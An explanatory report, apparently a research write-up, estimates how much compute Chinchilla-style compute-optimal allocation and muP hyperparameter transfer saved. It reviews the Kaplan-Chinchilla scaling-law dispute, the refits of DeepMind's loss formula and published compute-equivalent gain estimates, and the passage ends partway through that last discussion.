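# How much compute Chinchilla scaling and hyperparameter transfer saved

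## What is a compute-equivalent gain, and what do the two techniques do?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers describe the scale of its training by the number of parameters (N), the adjustable values inside the network, and the number of tokens (D), the words and word fragments it processes during training. They measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training the largest models is so expensive that a developer can usually afford only one full run. The developer must therefore decide beforehand how large to make the model, how much text to train it on and which settings to use.

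Two 2022 papers address these choices. A team at DeepMind concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and it trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, to test this. A second team, whose lead authors were at Microsoft, showed how to use maximal-update parametrization (μP) to find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Both results let developers get more out of the same hardware, and the usual unit for measuring how much more is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

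### Parameters, tokens and loss

For each token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. Training compute C is therefore approximately

C ≈ 6ND.

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this shortcut with a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND, so the difference matters little. By the shortcut, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 5.0 × 10^23 (DeepMind's own figure is 5.76 × 10^23). The two models used about the same compute but divided it differently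 between parameters and tokens.

Training loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and described the final loss of each by the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The first term, E, is the loss of an ideal predictor. No model can get below it, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained transformer (the standard network design for language models) of that size falls short of the ideal. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, in a finite number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how fast each penalty shrinks. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34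 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the same data and got different values. With the original values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by about 18%. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that a developer's choices can affect.

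### The gain as a number and as a function

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain for improvements that developers add after training, such as access to a web browser. They measure performance with and without the improvement at the same training compute C, then estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the improved performance without it. The gain is C′/C. Training has to be optimal in both cases, since otherwise the ratio would also reflect training mistakes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the idea to training itself, where an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

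A single number is enough to describe the gain from many techniques, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that for some the gain changes with the compute budget. They define a CEG function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A CEG multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen budget. In their experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM, an older network design, depended on the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly easy loss level and 29 times to reach a harder one.

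An invented example shows how a gain that grows with scale can mislead. Suppose the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss and the new method needs 50, and that to reach a lower loss the old method needs 400 and the new one 100. A developer with 100 units can match the old result with half the compute, a gain of 2, or use all 100 units on the new method and reach a loss for which the old method would have needed 400, a gain of 4. Both figures are right. The first starts from the old method's budget, as Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues do, and the second starts from the new method's, as in the recipe of Davidson and colleagues. The two agree when the gain is constant, but if it grows with scale, a figure is hard to interpret without its budget and starting point. Here we read f(C) at the old method's budget.

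Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by compute-equivalent gains. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method whose gain is 2 amounts to 2 × 10^24 effective FLOP, measured against the old method. The gain doesn't apply to a developer who never used the old method. Multiplying gains from separate experiments is also unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reverted four of its components to older versions. The product of the individual gains was 3.55, but their scaling fits gave a combined gain of only 1.33, and individual training curves gave 2.7.

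### The best division of a budget

The loss formula and the compute formula together determine how to divide a fixed budget. With C fixed, a choice of N leaves D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

A larger model shrinks the second term and swells the third, because it leaves compute for fewer tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives

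αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best division of compute, 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more tokens. If one would lower it more than the other, the developer can do better by moving compute toward it. Gopher was far from this balance. With the original constants, limited size accounts for about 0.05 of its reducible loss and limited data for about 0.25.

Solving for N, and then for D, yields the optimum as Hoffmann and colleagues state it:

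N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The number of tokens per parameter, D*/N*, then changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)) (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025). This ratio is constant if α and β are equal, but with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 it rises by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute.

Before Chinchilla, the standard advice came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Under its rule, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a tenfold increase in budget makes the model about 5.5 times larger but adds only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent for N and got values between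 0.46 and 0.50, which means model size and data should grow almost equally. Their result is usually quoted as about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the budget is 120N², and Gopher's budget gives a model of 69 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Chinchilla. The 20 comes from the first of the three methods; the fitted loss formula gives more data per parameter. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

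### From loss to compute

At the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed proportion, β to α. Both therefore shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and so does their sum:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The original constants make this exponent 0.154. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on another dataset, C4, holding α and β equal. They found 0.353 for both, which makes the compute exponent 0.176. A range of 0.15 to 0.18 covers both estimates.

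Because these exponents are small, loss falls slowly as compute grows, and a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The compute required is proportional to (L − E) raised to the power −6.5 (or −5.7, with the C4 exponents). The old method would therefore need 6 to 7% more compute to cut reducible loss by 1%. A new method that achieves the same cut without extra compute saves about 6% of that larger budget. The exponent varies between experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in their own experiments, which used transformers of at most 29 million parameters and a different tokenizer and dataset from DeepMind's. With that exponent, cutting reducible loss by 1% would take about 11% more compute.

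The compute equivalent of a percentage change in loss depends on whether the percentage refers to total or reducible loss. With the best division of Gopher's budget, the original constants give a total loss of about 1.93, of which only 0.24 is reducible. One percent of the total loss is therefore 8% of the reducible loss, and is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute. The irreducible loss, E, can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from a fit, so a different fit changes how much compute a given change in loss is equivalent to.

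Experimenters often avoid the formula by training the old method at several compute budgets and interpolating between the results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimisers this way, interpolating linearly between the baseline's measured losses to find the compute at which it would have matched the new optimiser. Noise limits the precision of this approach. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), which uses much the same method, estimates that identical runs differ by about 0.1% in final loss. If that held at Gopher's budget, it would correspond to about 5% of compute, and smaller gains would be undetectable in a single pair of runs.

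The same conversion applies to a badly divided budget. Let r be the ratio of the chosen model size to the best one, N/N*. For a fixed budget the data then fall short by the same factor, and the reducible loss exceeds its minimum by the factor

Φ(r) = (β·r^(−α) + α·r^β)/(α+β).

The gain from correcting the division is Φ raised to the power (α+β)/(αβ), which is the 6.5 from above. A model twice too large has 2.3% too much reducible loss, and correcting its size gives a gain of only 1.16. For a model eight times too large, the gain is about 3.4. Modest errors in size therefore waste little compute, but the error can grow. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) shows that when developers scale N as a power of C with an exponent other than the optimal one, the penalty eventually grows as a power of compute. The Kaplan rule uses such an exponent if the Chinchilla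 rule is right, so the gain from switching between them has to be a CEG function.

### Three savings

μP works on a different part of the problem, the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. It scales the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer with the width of the network, in such a way that the best settings stay about the same as the network grows. A developer can then tune a small proxy model and copy the result to the large target model, without tuning the latter at all.

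The two techniques can save compute in three ways. Better allocation lowers the compute that the final run needs to reach a given loss. Hyperparameter transfer lowers the compute used for tuning, which consists of trial runs before the final one. It may also lower the compute needed in the final run, if its settings are better than those the developer would otherwise have used. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the transfer method, lists the reduced tuning compute and the better final model as separate benefits. They should be kept separate because they are calculated differently.

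Savings on the final run, whether from allocation or from hyperparameters, convert directly into a gain. If a fraction d of the run's compute was wasted, in the sense that a better run would reach the same loss with the remaining 1 − d, then

CEG = C/((1 − d)C) = 1/(1 − d).

Wasting 10% of compute corresponds to a gain of 1.11, wasting 50% to 2, and wasting 75% to 4. Conversely, a gain of κ saves a fraction 1 − 1/κ of compute, which is how *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports its results. A large claimed gain can rest on a small difference in the estimate of waste, d, because the gain rises steeply when d is high. Raising the estimate from 50% to 60% moves the gain from 2 to 2.5, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% moves it from 5 to 10.

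The tuning bill does not convert in this way. Cheaper tuning leaves the final run exactly where it was: the same compute, the same settings, the same loss. Its gain, by the definition above, is 1. What the developer has is some spare compute, which it can spend on a longer final run or on something else altogether. Suppose tuning used to cost a fraction t of the final run and now costs a fraction s. If all the spare compute goes into the final run, and the tuning bill itself stays as it is, the total budget of (1 + t)C pays for a run larger by

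t − s, as a fraction of C.

Yang and colleagues report that tuning a model of 6.7 billion parameters used 7% as much compute as pretraining it. If the developer would otherwise have used 50%, tuning compute fell by a factor of seven, but the freed compute could enlarge the final run by only 43%. If tuning instead fell from 10% to 1% of pretraining compute, the reduction would be tenfold, but the final run could grow by only 9%. The final run can never grow by more than the compute previously used for tuning. Davidson and colleagues similarly report the one-time cost of an improvement separately from its gain.

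Hyperparameter transfer can save compute on the search for good settings or on the final training run, and which it saves depends largely on what the developer would have done without it. Yang and colleagues write that tuning at full size is not feasible for models with billions of parameters. A developer in that position would have guessed its settings from experience with smaller models, so the benefit of transfer, if there is one, appears in the loss of the final run. A developer who would have run a full search on the target model would have found good settings anyway, and saves mainly on the search. Crediting μP with both the full compute of an exhaustive search and the full improvement over a guess would be double counting, because the developer would have done only one of the two. However, Yang and colleagues expect a μP model to outperform a conventionally parametrized one even after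 a search for the latter's best learning rate, and in their widest transformer it did. If that holds at the frontier, μP would save some compute on the final run in either case.

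## Why do the published rules for dividing compute disagree?

When compute increases a thousandfold, Kaplan and colleagues' rule, N ∝ C^0.73, makes the best model about 155 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, roughly N ∝ C^0.5, makes it about 32 times larger. Both teams trained transformers on large collections of text and looked for the lowest loss at a given budget, so most of the difference must come from how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Researchers have since explained it fairly well. A narrower disagreement, over the constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, has been harder to settle. It matters here because those constants determine how much compute the better division saved.

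### Errors that shrink with scale

To find the exponent, researchers plot the best model size against compute on logarithmic axes and measure the slope of the line. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments contained errors that affected small models much more than large ones. These errors made the best model size look too small at low budgets, which made the line too steep. An error of the same proportion at every budget would have shifted the line without changing its slope.

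One error was that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary, out of both N and C. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in a small one the table can be a large share of the parameters. The smallest model in DeepMind's study had a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and a width of 512, so the table accounted for 16 million of its roughly 42 million parameters. In the largest model, it accounted for 165 million of about 15 billion.

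The loss formula shows what this does to the exponent. The table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the other parameters grow as width squared times depth, or as width cubed if depth keeps pace with width. In a very small model, where the table dominates, the true N therefore grows only as the cube root of the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. Measured in counted parameters, the size penalty then has the exponent α/3 instead of α, and the exponent for the best model size changes from β/(α+β) to

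β/(α/3 + β).

If α and β are equal, this exponent is 3/4 instead of 1/2. An experiment whose models range from tiny to large will measure a value between the two.

Pearce and Song made this case in 2024, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated a study that counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues did and used similarly small models, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Pearce and Song found that including the embeddings raised the fitted α from 0.135 to 0.366. With a data exponent β of 0.366, that increase changes the rule from N ∝ C^0.73 to N ∝ C^0.50. These exponents match Kaplan's and Chinchilla's so closely partly by luck, because this β comes from a different fit, but the effect is clearly large enough to matter.

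Hoffmann and colleagues had offered another explanation, the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and much of the final improvement in loss comes as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and used the loss partway through a longer run as the loss of a shorter one. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. This made short runs look less useful than they were, so at a low budget a smaller model trained for longer looked like the better choice. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to scale, because most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million, and the line bends slightly as budgets grow.

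Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested these explanations in *Resolving discrepancies in compute-optimal scaling of language models* (2024). They trained models on two open web datasets, reproduced the Kaplan rule, and then corrected the suspected errors one after another until their exponent agreed with Hoffmann's. They counted the compute of the output layer, which turns the network's last internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They then shortened the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, and finally tuned the optimizer's settings separately at each scale. The careful lowering of the learning rate that Hoffmann and colleagues had stressed was not essential.

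Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup that was too long for short runs. It lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 42 million parameters should see only 0.8 billion tokens, so its run would end while the learning rate was still rising. The batch size of half a million tokens was also too large for such a model. It allows only about 1,600 updates, and small models do better with more updates on smaller batches. Both problems make short runs look bad at low compute budgets but matter little at high ones.

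Part of Kaplan's error therefore came from badly tuned small models, which makes the savings from allocation harder to separate from the savings from hyperparameters. A developer who switched from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla allocation saved compute on the final run by dividing it better, but better tuning of the small models would have already prevented some of the waste in the large runs that followed.

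### Three methods and two answers

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division in three ways, partly from the same runs.

For the training-curve method, the team trained models with between 70 million and 10 billion parameters. It trained each size four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. It then smoothed and interpolated each run's loss curve to estimate the loss at every amount of compute (C) along the way. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, it found the run with the lowest loss and recorded how many parameters (N) and tokens (D) that run had used. Fitting a line to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

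For the parabola method, the team fixed nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, at each one. Each model got the number of tokens that used up the budget. Very small models did badly because of their size, and very large ones because they saw too little text, so the final loss was lowest at a size in between. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and drew a line through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D.

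For the formula method, the team fitted its loss formula to the final losses of all these runs at once and derived the best division from the fitted constants. It measured the misfit on the logarithm of the loss with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. To find the constants with the smallest misfit, the team ran the L-BFGS optimizer from many starting points. The resulting exponents were 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

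These exponents are close, but they imply different model sizes for a large run. For Gopher's budget, the formula method gives 40 billion parameters, while the training-curve and parabola methods give something near the 70 billion that DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. The main cause of this gap was a fault in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues had reasonably attributed it to the bend in the line. They suggested that the Huber loss had treated the low-budget runs as outliers, so the fit followed the high-budget runs, where the bend makes the optimal model smaller.

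### The 2024 refit

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to repeat the formula fit. DeepMind had not published the losses of its runs, but one of its figures plots them as dots, whose position gives model size and compute and whose colour gives the loss. As *Chinchilla Scaling* describes, the team extracted the dots from the figure's vector graphics, matched each colour to the colour scale and recovered 245 runs. It dropped five with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the remaining 240, with this result:

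L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original fit, with the precise constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in comments in their paper's TeX source, was

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849.

The two fits differ mainly in E and β. Those differences are far larger than chance would produce, but the differences in A, B and α are not statistically significant individually.

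The original constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons, the simpler of which is rounding. The paper's text gives β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens, which adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss. Rounding the constants also lowers the best model size for Gopher's budget from the 40 billion parameters that DeepMind reported to 32 billion. It accounts for about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood, the replication's measure of fit, between the published constants and the refit.

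The remaining gap comes from the optimizer. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber loss over their runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the loss smaller, and an optimizer such as L-BFGS stops when further steps improve the loss by less than a preset amount. With the settings DeepMind used, a run whose loss the formula misses by 1% adds about 0.00001 to the total. Over 400 such runs, the sum is 0.004 and the average is 0.00001. The remaining improvements in the average fell below the threshold, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors, publicly confirmed this explanation after the first version of the replication appeared.

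The early stop also explains the narrow confidence interval that had helped to raise suspicion. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for N an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The replication found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have needed 2,500 times as much data, or about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had between 400 and 500. It had computed the interval by refitting the formula to random resamples of its runs, a standard method called bootstrapping. Each refit also stopped early, so the constants stayed close to their starting values and varied little between resamples.

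When the optimizer runs to the end, the formula method agrees with the other two. The exponent for N rises to 0.513, and the recommended amount of data falls from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives the figure of 70 for the original constants, but their ratio depends on the budget. It is about 60 at Gopher's budget and reaches 70 at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement between methods is probably the best evidence for the refit, since the training-curve and parabola methods never used the faulty constants. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore still holds after the correction.

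### How firm are the new constants?

The refit relies on losses read from the colours in a picture. The colour scale had 256 steps, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so the team had to assume that each label was level with its value. By the original constants, the reducible loss at Gopher's budget is about 0.24, so an error of 0.01 is about 4% of it. Random errors largely cancel over 240 runs, but a systematic error in reading the axis or the colour scale would not.

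Some of the constants have large uncertainties. A is 482 with a standard error of 125, and B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The uncertainty on B is less serious than it looks, because changes in B and β can offset each other. If β rises by one standard error, 0.02, B has to grow by a factor of about 1.6 to keep the data penalty at 30 billion tokens unchanged, and that increase is about one standard error of B. Such pairs of constants predict almost the same losses within the range of the experiments. Their predictions diverge outside that range, and Gopher's budget is well over a hundred times the largest that DeepMind used in the parabola method.

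The fit also depends on whether the five omitted runs are included. They had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute, which nobody has explained. Leaving them out is defensible, because no developer would train a model on so little text, but including them changes β from 0.366 to 0.452 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. The replication reports that the best ratio is still 25.6 tokens per parameter with these runs included, which is difficult to reconcile with its own constants. The exponent it prints for N in this case is 0.512, but the printed α and β give 0.567, and at Gopher's budget the printed constants imply only about 6 tokens per parameter.

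The reported model sizes were also in doubt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated the parameter counts of DeepMind's 50 models from their published widths, depths and other dimensions. The standard formula's count differed from the reported one for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A variant with five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 reported counts. Repeating the refit with the reported counts and with those from each formula kept the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter and did not significantly change any of the five constants.

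The same study also altered the model sizes to see what would break the result. Multiplying every size by a constant changes A and shifts the recommended ratio, but the ratio stays about as steady across compute budgets as before. Adding or subtracting a constant disrupts the ratio more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Shifts of up to about 40 million parameters in either direction moved α between 0.199 and 0.481, and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Kaplan and colleagues' omission of embedding parameters skewed their results by the same mechanism, which the study reproduced on DeepMind's data. The study offers only limited reassurance, because it used the replication's code and varied only the model sizes, and so can't reveal errors in the losses.

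### Bias in the parabola method

The parabola method, which developers use most, gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect data, although it had seemed unaffected by the dispute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the error and lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the method's users.

If α and β are equal, the curve of loss against model size at a fixed budget is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola is exactly right. If they differ, one side of the curve is steeper, and the parabola's lowest point shifts toward the gentler side. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct but the model size is off by a constant factor. The error is small for noise-free data generated from the original Chinchilla constants. If the trial models range from a sixteenth of the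 best size to sixteen times that size, the method gives about 5% too few tokens at 10^24 FLOP. If they range from half to double the best size, the error is 0.3%.

Badly centred experiments do more harm. An experimenter has to choose which model sizes to train before knowing which is best, and may set the range too high or too low. If the range is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected. If the range is further off at larger budgets, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further the experimenter extrapolates. Czech and colleagues see signs of both problems in the published curves for Chinchilla, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama 3.

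They call the compute wasted by an imperfect division the deadweight compute loss. If a developer spends a budget C with an imperfect division, and a perfect division would have reached the same loss with a smaller budget, C_eq, the deadweight compute loss is C − C_eq. The wasted fraction d is this difference divided by C.

Czech and colleagues' main example is Llama 3 405B, for which Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They digitized the losses of Meta's small-scale runs and applied the parabola method, which gave an exponent for D of 0.5368, matching Meta's reported 0.537. Compared with a direct fit of the loss formula to the same data, this recommends about 60% too many tokens and a correspondingly smaller model. The error wastes 6.5% of the budget, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 13%, converted from their dollar range. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the compute of Gopher,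 but avoiding it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.07. The asymmetry of the loss formula can't explain this much waste, because α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3. In a simulation with the same constants, a narrow range of sizes and a centre that drifted to three times the best token count, the waste was only 0.2%. The rest must come from how Meta's trial runs were spread. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre runs and budgets without a clear valley, the parabola and formula methods gave nearly the same answer.

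The discrepancy is larger in DeepMind's own data. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, the parabola method's deadweight loss is 37.9% on the raw data and 12.5% after the same filtering, which correspond to gains of 1.61 and 1.14. Czech and colleagues calculate the deadweight loss by treating one formula fit as the truth, so it measures how far two methods disagree, not how much compute DeepMind wasted. The constants of that fit are also in dispute. As a check on their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the DeepMind runs below 10^21 FLOP. Depending on how they measured the misfit, β was between 0.41 and 0.46, compared with 0.366 in the Epoch refit.

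### Different constants that fit equally well

The data may also fit more than one set of constants equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of training runs, including digitized data from Chinchilla and Llama 3. They fitted the formula to each by DeepMind's procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predictions for much larger models, with compute up to 300 times that of the largest run and 20 tokens per parameter. The compute required to reach a given loss differed between the extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

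For the Chinchilla data, 300 times the largest budget is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, not far above what DeepMind used to train either Gopher or Chinchilla. The ambiguity therefore affects the scale at which one would want to use the formula.

The factors of 14 and 146 measure the spread between the most extreme acceptable fits. Unlike ordinary error bars, they don't show which values in between are likely. Some of the spread comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a slower algorithm that can prove how close it has come to the best possible fit, and found that the standard procedure's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. A better fit would leave fewer acceptable alternatives and usually a narrower range. But Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the extreme fits from a limited number of starting points, so the true range at a given quality of fit may be wider than they found.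 Their algorithm could not yet establish the best fit for the full five-constant formula, because the calculation required too much compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei did settle the question for a simpler case with artificial data. Two curves with three constants each, both within 1% of the best possible fit to ten points, differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they predicted for the same loss. The data came from a curve that changes slope partway, chosen to produce this effect, so the example proves only that near-perfect optimization doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Larger test runs can remove it. One of the four datasets, Delphi, comes with seven such runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, held back from the fit to check its predictions.

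Researchers also disagree about what a good fit should minimise. Czech and colleagues prefer squared errors in the loss itself, because these suit the noise they observed and make the constants much easier to find. Mlodozeniec and Frei keep DeepMind's Huber loss on the logarithm of the loss because, in their experience, it extrapolates better, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### The exponents agree better than the constants

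Later studies fairly clearly support Hoffmann over Kaplan on how fast model size should grow with compute. Czech and colleagues compiled exponents from many published experiments. For ordinary transformers trained on text, recent estimates of the exponent for N run from 0.45 to about 0.58, and Meta's 0.537 for D implies 0.46 for N. With exponents in this range, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the best model 22 to 55 times larger, compared with 155 times under Kaplan's rule. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between datasets. DeepSeek found 0.450 on an early version of its own training data, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2, an open web dataset, and concluded that better data favour larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. "Roughly equal scaling" is therefore a fair summary for text, but there may be no universal exponent. Estimates vary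 more for models that also handle images or sound.

The constants are less certain. The table below compares fits to DeepMind's runs. The last two columns show the best division of a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP (DeepMind's figure for Gopher), calculated by applying the formula to each fit.

| Fit | E | α | β | Exponent for N | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
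| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Epoch refit | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 72 billion | 18 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.56 | 117 billion | 7 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 | 124 billion | 6 |

These fits don't deserve equal weight. The original constants come from a search that stopped too early, and Czech and colleagues fitted theirs as a software test, using a subset of the data that ends far below Gopher's budget. The Epoch refit is the best available choice because it is the only one that agrees with the training-curve and parabola methods. But it is still imprecise, and at 10^26 FLOP and above, *Chinchilla Scaling* finds anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter compatible with the data.

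The original constants give a larger estimated saving than the Epoch refit for two reasons. First, they put Gopher further from its best size. With 280 billion parameters, it was nine times too large by the rounded constants and four times too large by the refit. Second, a given excess of loss corresponds to more compute under the original constants. One percent of reducible loss is equivalent to about 6.5% of compute with the original constants and about 5.6% with the refit.

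## How much compute did Chinchilla's division save?

Two groups have published estimates of the gain from replacing the Kaplan allocation with the Chinchilla allocation. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 4 for one on the scale of PaLM (Google, 2022, 540 billion parameters). Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 for a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The two groups use different methods, and at PaLM's budget the formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives about 26 instead of 4. Both estimates compare the two allocation rules and don't use the allocations that developers actually chose. For GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM as they were trained, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla allocation is between 1.6 and 2.0, according to the Epoch refit.

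### Two published calculations

Ho and colleagues compared the Kaplan and Chinchilla loss formulas. For a given compute budget, they calculated the lowest loss possible under the Kaplan formula, then the budget needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The gain is the first budget divided by the second. They stopped at PaLM because Google probably trained it before the Chinchilla rule was known, while OpenAI probably used the rule for GPT-4.

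This method assumes that a loss of 2.0 means the same performance under both formulas, which is doubtful. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. DeepMind used its own mixture of web pages, books, news and code, with a vocabulary of about 32,000. A larger vocabulary generally splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their formulas depend on the tokenization and have no deeper meaning.

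The Kaplan formula has no irreducible loss, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as compute grows. With Kaplan and colleagues' published constants, the lowest loss it allows at PaLM's budget is about 1.58. The original Chinchilla formula has an irreducible loss of 1.69, so under it no amount of compute would bring a model down to 1.58, and the calculation would have no answer. Ho and colleagues must have adjusted one of the formulas or used other constants, but the appendix describing the calculation doesn't list the constants.

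Their baseline is uncertain too. Kaplan and colleagues published two formulas for loss. They derived the rule N ∝ C^0.73 from the one based on model size and training steps. The other is based on model size and data, and describes models trained on a limited dataset until they stop improving. Minimising this other formula at GPT-3's budget gives about 137 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens, or 2.8 tokens per parameter. This may be why Ho and colleagues consider GPT-3's actual ratio, 1.7, close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended, although the recommended rule gives about 0.2.

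Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing losses by using only one formula. They assume that Chinchilla's loss formula is true and that developers followed the Kaplan allocation, which they write as

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27.

They insert these values into the loss formula and find the smaller budget with which the best division would have reached the same loss. Nothing changes except the division. The gain is then

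M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The two terms in brackets are the penalties for limited model size and limited data under the Kaplan allocation. Their exponents are 0.73 × 0.34 and 0.27 × 0.28. The power of 6.5 converts reducible loss into compute.

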